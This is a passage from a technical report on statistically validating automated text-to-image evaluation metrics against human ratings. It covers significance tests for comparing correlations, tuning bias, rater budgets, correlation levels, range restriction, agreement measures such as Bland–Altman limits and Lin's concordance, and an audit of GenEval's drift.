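If rAB is 0.80, K is 0.182 and t is 2.18. With n − 3, or 97, degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.03, which is significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. If rAB is 0.50, t is 1.45 and p is 0.15. A test that wrongly treated the two correlations as coming from separate sets of images would give a p of 0.23. When two metrics agree closely, chance variation in the sample affects their correlations with human ratings more similarly, so a given difference between those correlations is stronger evidence.

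Papers should therefore report the correlation between the two metrics (rAB) or release the scores, although some differences are clear without it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the checklist correlated with the human ratings of 200 pictures at 0.692, and VQAScore at 0.457. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated, Williams' test would give a p-value of about 0.001, assuming the pictures are independent.

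Williams' test, like Fisher's interval, assumes bell-shaped data and independent images. A paired bootstrap doesn't require bell-shaped data. It repeatedly resamples the images, computes both metrics' correlations with human ratings on the same sample, and records the difference. If the middle 95 percent of these differences excludes zero, the two correlations differ significantly. Resampling whole prompts, generators and raters, as before, also accounts for dependence between images.

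A permutation test instead estimates how large a difference could arise if the two metrics were interchangeable. The program first standardises each metric's scores to put them on the same scale. It then swaps the two metrics' scores for each image with probability one half, and recalculates the difference between the correlations. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference is at least as large as the original one. If several images share a prompt, the program should swap their scores together.

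Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared how often the tests detected a real difference between metrics. They weakened ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, by computing it on only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the full version's advantage more often than the other tests. Williams' test almost never detected it when the researchers compared whole summarization systems, of which there were only 16.

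They attribute this partly to the metrics' modest correlations. Translation metrics often correlate with human scores at about 0.9. In one German–English contest, Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When the researchers lowered the average correlation to 0.6, only 3 differences were significant. Their experiment did not measure how often each test reports a difference that doesn't exist.

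A contest that compares 231 pairs of metrics also needs a stricter threshold. Even if all the metrics were equally good, about 12 pairs on average would differ significantly at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false positive unlikely but real differences harder to detect.

### Tuning on the validation ratings

A metric's correlation with human ratings is biased upwards if its developers used the same ratings to choose its settings, such as the judge model's instructions, the pass mark for a detector, or the rule for combining the answers to several questions into one score.

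Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the instructions, each of which would correlate at 0.60 with the panel means over an unlimited number of images. On a sample of 100 images, some versions will correlate better than others by chance. If these chance errors were independent across versions, the highest of the 20 correlations would average about 0.71. Because all 20 versions score the same images, they share some of the error, and the highest correlation is inflated less. If half the error variance were shared, it would average about 0.68. The interval from Fisher's formula does not account for choosing the best of several versions.

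The remedy is to choose all the settings on one set of rated images and calculate the published correlation once, on a separate set. The developer should split the images by prompt so that images from the same prompt don't end up in both sets. If there are too few ratings for this, the developer can divide the prompts into, say, five parts, tune on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The developer must redo the tuning each time without looking at the test part.

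Fukiage's study shows that the direction of the bias matters. It compared the generators with 12 image encoders, models that turn pictures into vectors. Fukiage chose each encoder's best layer by its correlation with the same human ratings, and says that this deliberately favours the encoders. The best generators still correlated more strongly with the ratings, so the choice of layers can't explain their lead. However, the study's highest correlation, 0.84 for pictures of faces, is that of the best of 25 generators, so it would probably be slightly lower on new faces.

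### Dividing a budget between images and raters

With a fixed number of ratings, researchers can have many images rated a few times each or fewer images rated more times each. The collections that Wiles and colleagues list range from two ratings per image in TIFA to 25 in DrawBench.

The table shows four ways to allocate 600 ratings. The calculations assume independent images, a reliability of 0.4 for single ratings, and a judge model that correlates at 0.80 with the true averages. The last column divides the interval by the correlation ceiling to show how precisely each design estimates the 0.80 correlation.

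| Design | Expected r | 95% interval | Interval divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 images, 1 rating each | 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| 300 images, 2 ratings each | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| 200 images, 3 ratings each | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| 60 images, 10 ratings each | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.90 |

The design with 60 images produces the highest correlation but the least precise estimate, so 200 images would be better for measuring how good the judge model is. Collecting only one rating per image leaves no way to estimate the reliability, which is needed to calculate the ceiling. If single ratings had a reliability of only 0.2, the corrected interval would be only slightly wider with ten ratings per image than with three. Extra images also add less information if they come from the same few prompts.

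Several recent simulations seem to favour larger panels. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to real collections of ratings, including comments rated for toxicity. The simulator generated human ratings, answers from a model with the same distribution, and answers from a slightly distorted copy. They looked for the split of the rating budget, between more items and more ratings per item, that best distinguished the two models. When they measured the average distance from the human mean, more ratings per item helped most, in some cases up to 100. With 1,000 items, a significant difference required at least 25 ratings per item. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human mean, more items helped most.

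Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categorical ratings, with totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 ratings per item. On most of the five datasets, measuring accuracy against the most common human answer took the fewest total ratings when each item had only one or two. Measures that compare the whole distribution of answers usually needed more than ten per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the work for a wider audience and conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters.

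This advice does not carry over directly to validating an image metric. In the simulations, each model also gives several answers per item, so more responses per item average out the models' noise as well as the raters'. A judge model usually gives each image one score. The best design for a significance test can also include too few images to estimate a correlation usefully. For the toxicity comments, *Forest vs Tree* found a significant difference in distributions with 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment, which covers only about eight comments. With eight images, the interval for an r of 0.828 would run from 0.30 to 0.97. The toxicity simulation gave the narrowest confidence interval with five ratings per comment.

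*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) is closer to image validation because it measures the error in an estimated correlation. The researchers had people judge sample inputs to test written explanations of what individual neurons in an artificial network respond to. At $0.004 per rating, the error was smallest for most budgets with one or two raters per input, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. They chose 90 inputs with two raters each, which cost 72 cents per explanation, and expected a 12 to 16 percent error in the correlation.

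## Correlation per image, per category and per model

When several generators make pictures for the same prompts, the results form a grid, with a row for each generator and a column for each prompt. Researchers can correlate automated scores with human ratings across all the cells, within one row or column, or across the row averages. Each choice can produce a different coefficient for the same judge model. In the invented grid below, each cell gives a picture's automated score out of ten, followed by its panel mean.

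| Generator | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 3 | 6 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| B | 3 / 2 | 7 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| C | 8 / 3 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 8 / 5 | 6 / 4 |

These twelve pictures give four different values of Pearson r.

| What is correlated | r |
|---|---|
| All twelve pictures | 0.24 |
| Pictures for the same prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.09 |
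| Pictures from the same generator, averaged over generators | 0.00 |
| The three generator averages | 1.00 |

Gao and colleagues call these the global, input, item and system levels. When they ranked 32 text metrics, changing the level altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient did. They complain that some researchers don't specify which level they used.

Papers name these correlations inconsistently, so the name alone doesn't show which one was computed. "Sample-level correlation" in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) is an average of the correlations within each sample, although it sounds like a single correlation over all samples. Gao and colleagues use "item level" for comparisons among one system's outputs, whereas the "group-by-item" method in *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023)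 compares different systems' translations of the same text. Papers should therefore state what each data point represents.

### Averaging over a generator's pictures

The generator averages in the example lie on a straight line because the judge model's mistakes on single pictures cancel when averaged. A picture's score is its generator's usual level plus a deviation. Averaging n pictures from one generator keeps the usual level and divides the variance of the deviations by n if they are independent, just as averaging raters reduces their noise.

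The deviations in the grid cancel exactly, which rarely happens in real data. If they were random but equally large, and the study had many generators spread as widely as these three, the model-level correlation would be about 0.85 with 20 pictures per generator and 0.99 with 500. The judge model's scores would still not identify a generator's better pictures.

Averaging doesn't remove scoring errors that affect nearly all of a generator's pictures. If a judge model overrates a glossy style, a generator with that style gets an inflated score however many pictures it makes. The model-level correlation can then be lower than the image-level one, or even negative.

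In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared nine generators and a set of real photographs. CLIPScore was highest for the generator that people liked least and lowest for the photographs, which people ranked second. It put only 7 of the 45 pairs in the same order as people did. The correlation was about -0.79, but the paper reports its square, 0.63, which doesn't show that the correlation was negative.

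### Pooling easy and hard prompts

Suppose a study has four pictures that test colours and four that test counting. The colour pictures score 8, 8, 10 and 10, and have panel means of 4, 5, 4 and 5. The counting pictures score 2, 2, 4 and 4, and have panel means of 1, 2, 1 and 2. Within each category, r is 0 because people rate the high-scoring pictures no better than the low-scoring ones. Across all eight pictures, r is 0.90 because the colour pictures have both higher scores and higher ratings.

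This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. A program that gave 9 to every colour prompt and 3 to every counting prompt, without looking at the images, would have a correlation of 0.95 with the panel means, higher than the judge model's. Benchmark developers could run such a prompt-only program as a check. They could also subtract each category's mean score from its scores and its mean rating from its ratings before pooling, which would reduce the judge model's correlation here to 0.

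UmniBench's correlation of 0.828 may partly reflect this effect, since its cases come from 13 domains that probably differ in difficulty. Pooling can also hide a real relationship, for instance if the judge model scores counting much more leniently than people do but ranks pictures correctly within each category.

A pooled correlation is still the right one for some purposes, such as discarding bad pictures from a mixed collection. Pictures for counting prompts usually fail, so a program that gives them low scores helps with this task, provided the collection has the same mixture of prompts as the study. Those low scores don't help someone choose the best of several pictures for one prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the relevant one for that purpose. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Recommendation Explanations* (2024) makes a similar distinction for written movie recommendations.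 It advises comparing text generators through correlations within each user–movie pair, and using the whole dataset to study how satisfied different users are.

To diagnose a skill such as counting, researchers need to know whether the scores separate good counting pictures from bad ones. To claim that a generator is worse at counting than at colours, they also need scores that are comparable between the two categories. A correlation with one point per category tests part of this claim, but only if there are many categories. With only colours and counting, r would be 1 for any judge model that gave the colour pictures the higher average. Gao and colleagues dismiss a similar measure for text, with one point per input, because it may only reflect how difficult the inputs are, but a benchmark that reports which skills are hardest needs scores that reflect difficulty accurately.

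Ranking generators calls for a model-level comparison, since a leaderboard shows only averages.

### How the best metric changes with the task

Wiles and colleagues tested automated metrics on three tasks: scoring single pictures, choosing the better of two pictures for the same prompt, and ordering four generators. For single pictures, they measured the correlation between metric scores and human ratings, which their appendix defines as the average of the correlations within each generator. For pairs, they counted how often the metric's choice matched people's.

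For the ordering task, the researchers used the 1,256 prompts on which raters disagreed relatively little. People's ratings differed significantly between the two generators in five of the six pairs, and they checked whether each metric's scores showed the same differences. The table gives the first two results for the prompts from existing collections. DSG is a question-answering metric like TIFA, and VNLI is a model trained to judge whether a picture matches a text. Gecko and VQAScore can run on different underlying models, named in brackets.

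| Metric | Single pictures, Likert ρ | Pairs chosen correctly | Generator differences found, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.16 | 54.4% | 3, with 2 reversed |
| TIFA | 0.34 | 41.7% | 4 |
| DSG | 0.47 | 49.6% | 4 |
| VNLI | 0.49 | 54.4% | 4 |
| VQAScore (Gemini Flash) | 0.54 | 73.1% | 4 |
| Gecko (PaLM-2 and PaLI) | 0.55 | 62.1% | 5 |
| Gecko (Gemini Flash) | 0.58 | 72.2% | – |

Gecko with Gemini Flash is best at scoring single pictures, and VQAScore is very slightly better at choosing between two. On the prompts written to test particular skills, Gecko is best at both tasks and gets 78.8 percent of pairs right, compared with 76.5 percent for VQAScore.

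The differences are larger among the weaker metrics. CLIPScore's correlation on single pictures is less than half of TIFA's, but it ranks pairs correctly more often. It is the worst at ordering the generators, reversing two of the five differences, while TIFA reverses none. Ties may explain part of TIFA's poor result on pairs, since two pictures often pass the same share of questions.

Wiles and colleagues use a toy example to show how a metric can order pairs of images correctly but rank the models wrongly. Model A is much better than model B on one prompt and very slightly worse on two others, so A is better overall. One metric gives A's images 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and B's images 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. It orders every pair correctly, but B has a much higher average because the metric gives some prompts much higher scores than others. Another metric gives A 0.8, 0.7 and 0.72, and B 0.1, 0.69 and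 0.71. It ranks the two models correctly but gets two of the three pairs wrong.

Four generators are too few to settle which metric orders generators best. Human ratings showed differences in five of the six pairs. Gecko detected all five but also reported a difference between Imagen and SDXL, where human ratings showed none. TIFA and VNLI each missed one of the five and reported no false ones, so all three metrics match the human result on five of six pairs. Wiles and colleagues recommend that researchers on a tight budget test a metric against at least one format in which people rate single images and one in which they compare two.

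### Different metrics for different skills

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 metrics category by category against the same human ratings. It used 2,400 pictures with existing human scores from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations. The pictures came from six older generators and methods, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.

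| Category | Highest Spearman ρ | Second highest | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score, 0.772 | TIFA, 0.684 | 0.678 | 0.282 |
| Shape | ImageReward, 0.520 | DA Score, 0.463 | 0.405 | 0.291 |
| Texture | ImageReward, 0.734 | DA Score, 0.711 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| 2D position | VQAScore, 0.533 | HPS, 0.410 | 0.533 | 0.369 |
| 3D position | DSG, 0.427 | HPS and BLIP-2, 0.416 | 0.339 | 0.315 |
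| Other relations | HPS, 0.535 | ImageReward, 0.512 | 0.495 | 0.439 |
| Counting | TIFA, 0.526 | ImageReward, 0.484 | 0.473 | 0.223 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore, 0.638 | TIFA, 0.519 | 0.638 | 0.276 |

Six metrics each have the highest correlation with human ratings in at least one category. DA Score uses questions about each object and its attributes, which suits colours, while ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's choices between pictures. TIFA's correlation ranges from 0.684 on colour to 0.195 on 3D position, so a single coefficient would not describe its performance on either. VQAScore has the highest average over the eight categories, at 0.53, although it leads in only two. Two metrics that score only the picture's quality, without using the prompt, never exceed 0.2.

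Some of these leads are too small to trust. If the pictures are spread evenly, each category has 300, and the confidence interval for DSG's correlation of 0.427 on 3D position would run from about 0.33 to 0.52 even if all the pictures were independent. Several other metrics' correlations fall within that interval. Comparisons between categories are even less reliable, because one category may have noisier ratings or more similar pictures than another.

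Kasaei and colleagues also predicted the human scores from all 12 metrics together, using a separate linear formula for each category. PickScore, another preference-trained metric, received the largest weight for colour, 2.467, although its correlation with the human scores in that category was only 0.263. Its weight for 3D position was -2.801. The weights depend on each metric's units and on how much the metrics overlap, so they don't show which metric is best.

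They also worry that CLIPScore and some similar metrics use only a narrow part of their range, mostly between 0.25 and 0.5. A narrow range does not by itself weaken a correlation. The question-answering metrics have a more serious problem, because many of their scores are too close to the maximum to separate good pictures from better ones.

### When the pictures are too alike

Range restriction is the fall in correlation when the items compared differ less from one another. It can happen with no change in the judge model's accuracy. To see why, suppose that panel means follow a straight line plus an error:

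y = a + bx + e

Here x is the automated score, y is the panel mean, and b is the slope of the line. The line accounts for b²Var(x) of the variance in panel means, so:

r² = b²Var(x) / [b²Var(x) + Var(e)]

If a new set of pictures has less varied scores, Var(x) falls while b and Var(e) stay the same. When the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction u of its old value, the new correlation is:

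r_new = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

For an r of 0.83, halving the spread gives 0.415/√0.483, or 0.60, and quartering it gives 0.35. Adding enough very good and very bad pictures to double the original spread would raise r to 0.95. The judge model's typical error is the same number of rating points in every case. So r can be high on pictures from strong and weak generators together but much lower on pictures from the strong ones alone.

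The formula assumes that the line is straight, that the errors are equally large along its whole length, and that the researchers selected pictures by their automated scores. If they selected by human ratings instead, u is the change in the spread of the ratings, and the first two assumptions apply to the line that predicts scores from ratings. Judge models can break these assumptions. If a judge model gives the maximum score to every decent picture, its correlation among decent pictures will be lower than the formula predicts.

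Correlation is undefined when all the scores are equal. *UltraText Bench* (2026), which tests whether generators can reproduce long passages of text in pictures, comes close to this for its top-ranked generator, GPT Image 2. The benchmark's judge model gave 1,440 of that generator's 1,723 valid pictures 100 on all six ratings. Correlation with human ratings is therefore undefined for those 1,440 pictures, at least one of which contains degraded small characters. The 24 configurations on the leaderboard have average scores from 7.48 to 99.35, so a correlation over all of them could be high without revealing anything about those pictures. Ten people evaluated the scores, but the paper reports no statistics on their agreement with the judge model.

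### The outliers in machine translation

The clearest evidence of how much a few systems can affect a correlation comes from machine translation. In 2019, the organisers of WMT noticed that automated metrics agreed well with human ratings across all translation systems, but in 7 of 18 language pairs the correlation fell as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems. With only four systems left, it approached zero or became negative. This suggested that metrics might fail on high-quality translations.

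Mathur and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the correlation in a moving window of four or eight systems, ordered from worst to best. On German–English, BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth. For the top four, its correlation was -1. Another metric, ESIM, showed the opposite pattern. Across language pairs, the coefficients varied with no consistent relation to quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that correlations over so few, similar systems are unstable, and that the contest had too few systems to show whether metrics get worse as translations improve.

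Image benchmarks often have just as few data points. Koo and colleagues' metric, cFreD, compares generated pictures with reference pictures for the same prompts. They tested it on sets of ten, four and nine entries, where its squared correlation with human preference was 0.97, 0.73 and 0.33 respectively. With four entries, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the unsquared correlation would run from -0.60 to nearly 1.

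Mathur and colleagues then looked for outliers, meaning systems much better or worse than the rest. They divided each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of those distances, a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect, and removed systems with a ratio above 2.5. For example, if six generators had human scores of 2.0, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9, the first would have a ratio of 7.4 and the last 1.1. The rule uses only human scores because an unusual combination of human and automated scores may reflect a mistake by the metric, which should count against the metric.

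English–German had 22 systems, two of them outliers.

| Metric | r, all 22 systems | r, without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | -0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a human reference, correctly gave the worst system a low score. Its scores for the other 20 systems were unrelated to human judgment, although the 0.92 correlation alone would suggest that it was a good metric.

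The range-restriction formula helps separate YiSi-2's failure from the other declines. If removing the two systems cut the spread of human scores to a little over a third of its original size, the formula predicts roughly the first five declines. The same cut would have lowered YiSi-2's correlation from 0.92 to between 0.6 and 0.7, so a narrower range cannot explain its fall to -0.01. It can explain BLEU's decline. BLEU was no less accurate on the remaining systems, but the outliers had made its correlation of 0.97 look almost as good as ESIM's 0.99.

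Removing outliers can raise the correlation as well as lower it. On Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation rose from -0.57 to 0.82 when outliers were removed, because the metric had wrongly given a high score to a very poor system. Reporting only the second figure would conceal this serious error, so papers should give both.

### Counting correctly ordered pairs

People mostly use a leaderboard to decide which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also compared systems in pairs. When two translation systems differed by 3 to 5 BLEU points, a large gap in that field, human ratings showed no significant difference in about a quarter of cases.

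Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, turned this approach into the original, system-level form of pairwise accuracy, which is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. They avoided ordinary correlation because some metrics had different ranges of values for different languages, which makes pooled differences misleading. Pairwise accuracy uses only the sign of each difference. They used 2.3 million human ratings, and the table compares BLEU with COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings.

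| Pairs included | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human difference significant at 5% | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Human difference significant at 0.1% | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |

Accuracy rises partly because, in many of the excluded pairs, the order given by human raters was due to chance. But the excluded pairs are also the hardest, so pairwise accuracy, like correlation, depends on how different the systems are. For the 541 pairs with p-values between 0.05 and 0.001, COMET was right 90.6 percent of the time and BLEU 74.3 percent. A developer testing a small improvement can expect accuracy closer to these figures than to 99 percent.

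WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021, though not as its only measure. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) explains that the 2023 contest combined four equally weighted measures, including pairwise accuracy and Pearson r for whole systems, to cover uses such as filtering individual translations as well as ranking systems.

With few systems, pairwise accuracy is coarse. Four image generators form six pairs, so a metric can have only seven possible results. Even with 14 translation systems, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, found that 21 metrics shared just 11 distinct values. They proposed soft pairwise accuracy, the version that WMT has used for whole systems since 2024:

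SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_h − p_m|)

For each pair of systems, p_h and p_m are one-sided p-values calculated from the human scores and the metric's scores, respectively. Each value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and about 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. If p_h is 0.01 and p_m is 0.40, both sets of scores favor the first system, so plain accuracy gives full credit. The soft version gives only 0.61 because the metric's scores don't show a clear difference. If p_h is 0.48 and p_m is 0.52, plain accuracy gives 0 and the soft version gives 0.96.

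Soft accuracy gave all 21 metrics different values, and over six language pairs it found 31 percent more significant differences between metrics. One weakness, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* points out, is that a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. With enough texts or images, even tiny differences become certain, and soft accuracy then behaves like plain accuracy.

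The same paper proposes a measure for studies in which people rate some outputs and the metric scores many more. For each pair of systems, the researchers subtract one system's human score from the other's on each text, do the same with the metric's scores, and correlate the two sets of differences. The square of this correlation is roughly the share of human ratings that the metric makes unnecessary, so an r of 0.6 would mean about 36 percent fewer ratings. They average the result over all pairs. Because each correlation is calculated across texts, it doesn't become unstable when there are few systems.

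The human ratings in this method also correct the metric's bias, which adding more automated scores cannot do. When the researchers estimated the difference between two systems using only the scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, the 95 percent intervals were very narrow but contained the difference in human ratings only about 30 percent of the time. When they combined the same scores with some human ratings, the intervals contained that difference close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

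## How scores can follow human judgment and still be wrong

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, while agreement measures whether they are equal. Adding the same error to every score leaves all three correlation coefficients unchanged, so a high correlation can't support a claim about the level of the scores, such as the claim that a generator gets 75 percent of a benchmark's prompts right.

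### Measuring the distance between scores and ratings

To compare levels, both numbers have to be on the same scale. A score s between 0 and 1 converts to a rating between 1 and 5, and back, as follows:

rating = 1 + 4s

s = (rating − 1) / 4

A score of 0.75 becomes a rating of 4. Dividing the rating by 5 would wrongly convert the lowest rating, 1, to 0.2 instead of 0.

The conversion matches the ends of the two scales and assumes equal steps between them. But a picture that passes half of its questions may not deserve a 3, which HEIM defines as several minor discrepancies. Some of the difference between scores and ratings may therefore come from the labels rather than the judge model. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people the same question the program answers, such as whether the picture is correct. They can also fit a line that predicts ratings from scores, but this tests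 whether the predictions agree with human ratings, not whether the leaderboard scores do.

In this invented example, two judge models score four pictures. The converted scores are in brackets.

| Picture | Panel mean | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.00 (1) | 0.50 (3) |
| Q | 3 | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
| R | 4 | 0.50 (3) | 1.00 (5) |
| S | 5 | 0.75 (4) | 0.75 (4) |

The mean error is the average of a judge's score minus the panel mean. It is -1 for judge A, which is too strict, and 0 for judge B, whose errors of +1, -1, +1 and -1 cancel. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign, and is 1 for both judges. A paper should report both measures, because the mean error shows whether a judge consistently scores too high or too low, and the MAE shows how large its errors typically are.

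Bland–Altman limits show how widely the errors vary. They are the mean error plus and minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the errors, and they contain about 95 percent of the errors if these follow a bell curve. Judge A's errors are all -1, so both limits are -1, and adding one point to every score would correct them all. Judge B's limits are -2.26 and 2.26, and adding a constant to its scores would not help. The limits usually come with a plot of each picture's error against the average of its judge score and human rating, which shows whether the errors change as scores rise.

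Lin's concordance coefficient combines correlation and level in one number:

ρc = 2s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here s_xy is the covariance of the scores and the panel means, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The concordance coefficient equals Pearson r if the two averages and the two variances match, and is closer to zero otherwise. Judge A has an r of 1 and a concordance of 0.71, while judge B has 0.60 for both. Like Pearson r, concordance also falls when the pictures are more alike (range restriction), so it can't replace an error measured in rating points.

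### The GenEval audit

The clearest image example is GenEval, the detector-based benchmark that marks each picture right or wrong. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared GenEval's scores with human judgments of eight generators. Each generator made one picture for each of the 553 prompts. Six of them also made a second set from versions of the prompts that a language model had expanded into detailed descriptions. Three people answered yes or no to whether each picture matched its prompt, and the majority decided. This gave 14 sets of 553 pictures and 23,226 annotations. The human score is the percentage of pictures judged correct, so it can be compared directly with GenEval's score.

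| Generator | Human | GenEval | Error | Human, rewritten | GenEval, rewritten | Error, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | +2.3 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | -3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | -5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | -6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | -7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | -10.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | -10.2 | 95.3 | 79.6 | -15.7 |
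| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | -8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | -9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | -11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | -7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | -17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | -14.6 |

Each error in the table is GenEval's score minus the human score. The errors and the statistics in the next table were calculated for this report from the published scores. Two errors differ from the published deviations by 0.1 because of rounding.

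| Measure | Original prompts, 8 generators | Rewritten prompts, 6 generators |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Spearman ρ | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Mean error | -7.7 points | -10.7 points |
| Mean absolute error | 8.3 points | 10.7 points |
| Bland–Altman limits | -19.3 to 3.9 | -17.9 to -3.4 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.81 | 0.08 |

On the original prompts, GenEval's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with human scores, but GenEval scores Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points too low and ranks it third, although people score it highest. Reporting only the correlation would make the benchmark seem almost perfect. People score Gemini only 0.7 points above Qwen-Image, a difference of about four pictures, so the order of those two is uncertain. But they score it 5.4 points above Bagel, while GenEval scores it 3.4 points below Bagel. Kamath and colleagues note that papers often report gains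 of two to three points over earlier models, which is much less than GenEval's errors for most of these generators.

The errors also grow as the generators get better. GenEval's scores are slightly above the human ratings for the weakest generator and furthest below them for the strongest. The Bland–Altman limits treat all the errors as one group, so they don't describe the errors well at either end.

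With rewritten prompts, r falls to 0.48. Much of that value depends on Stable Diffusion 3 medium, which has the lowest score on both measures. Without it, r is -0.1. The other five generators have human scores within four points of one another, so small differences in how strictly GenEval scores each one are enough to change their order. The mean absolute error rises only from 8.3 to 10.7 points.

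None of these correlations is precise. Fisher's method gives confidence intervals of 0.88 to nearly 1 for the eight generators, -0.55 to 0.93 for the six, and -0.90 to 0.86 for the five. Even these intervals are too narrow, because four of the eight generators belong to one family and the generators were not a random sample. The estimates of the errors are more reliable because each is calculated from 553 pictures.

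A correction fitted to older generators would help only partly. A straight line fitted to the four Stable Diffusion models predicts a human score of 88.4 for Bagel and 91.8 for Qwen-Image, both within a point of the actual score. For Gemini it predicts 83.9, still 9.2 points too low.

### Benchmark drift

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. The judge model stays the same while the generators change and produce more pictures that it can't handle. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs. When Bagel correctly placed a toothbrush where birds usually appeared in those photographs, the detector labeled it a bird and the picture failed. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table is also likely to fail, because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much for GenEval's position rule.

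When GenEval came out in 2023, it agreed with human judgment in 83 percent of cases. The audit found that its scores were off by about three points or less for the two oldest generators, which predate the benchmark, and by an average of about 12 points for Flux, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini. The benchmark is also saturated, meaning that it has little room left to show improvement. With rewritten prompts, people judge at least 94.8 percent of the pictures from each of those four generators correct, but GenEval scores them between 79.6 and 87.2, which makes it look as if they could still improve a lot.

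The original validation complicates this account. Ghosh and colleagues reported a GenEval score of 0.50 and a human score of 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. IF-XL, the best generator of the time, scored 0.61 on GenEval and 0.72 with human raters. That 11-point gap at release was as large as the one for Qwen-Image two years later, though the human scores covered only 100 of the prompts, which may account for part of it. The human standard also changed. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 57 percent with raters in the original study and 42.5 percent with those in the audit. The original study asked separately about counts, colors and positions, while the audit asked whether the picture matched the prompt.

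A gap can also widen without the judge becoming any less reliable. Suppose a program wrongly fails a share m of correct pictures and wrongly passes a share f of incorrect ones. If H is the share of pictures that people judge correct, the expected automated score is:

A = (1 − m)H + f(1 − H)

Wrong passes offset wrong failures for a weak generator, but a strong generator produces few incorrect pictures to pass by mistake, so wrong failures outnumber wrong passes. With m and f both fixed at 13 percent, a value chosen to fit the audit, the formula comes within 1.4 points of GenEval's score on the original prompts for six of the eight generators. It predicts 44.5 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 81.4 for Qwen-Image. But it is 4.2 points too high for Flux and 6.5 too high for Gemini.

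A fixed, fairly inaccurate judge would therefore produce much of the widening as generators improved. Only the results for Flux and Gemini clearly suggest that the judge is less accurate on some newer pictures. An audit would have to report wrong passes and wrong failures for each generator to separate the two causes, though the result is equally misleading for leaderboard users in both cases.

*EPIC* (2026) describes a method for making image generators follow complex prompts. GenEval marked 227 of the method's pictures wrong, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them, or 84 percent, to be correct. This check used another AI model rather than people, and it covered only pictures that GenEval had failed, so it doesn't show how many bad pictures GenEval passed.

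### Errors that cancel

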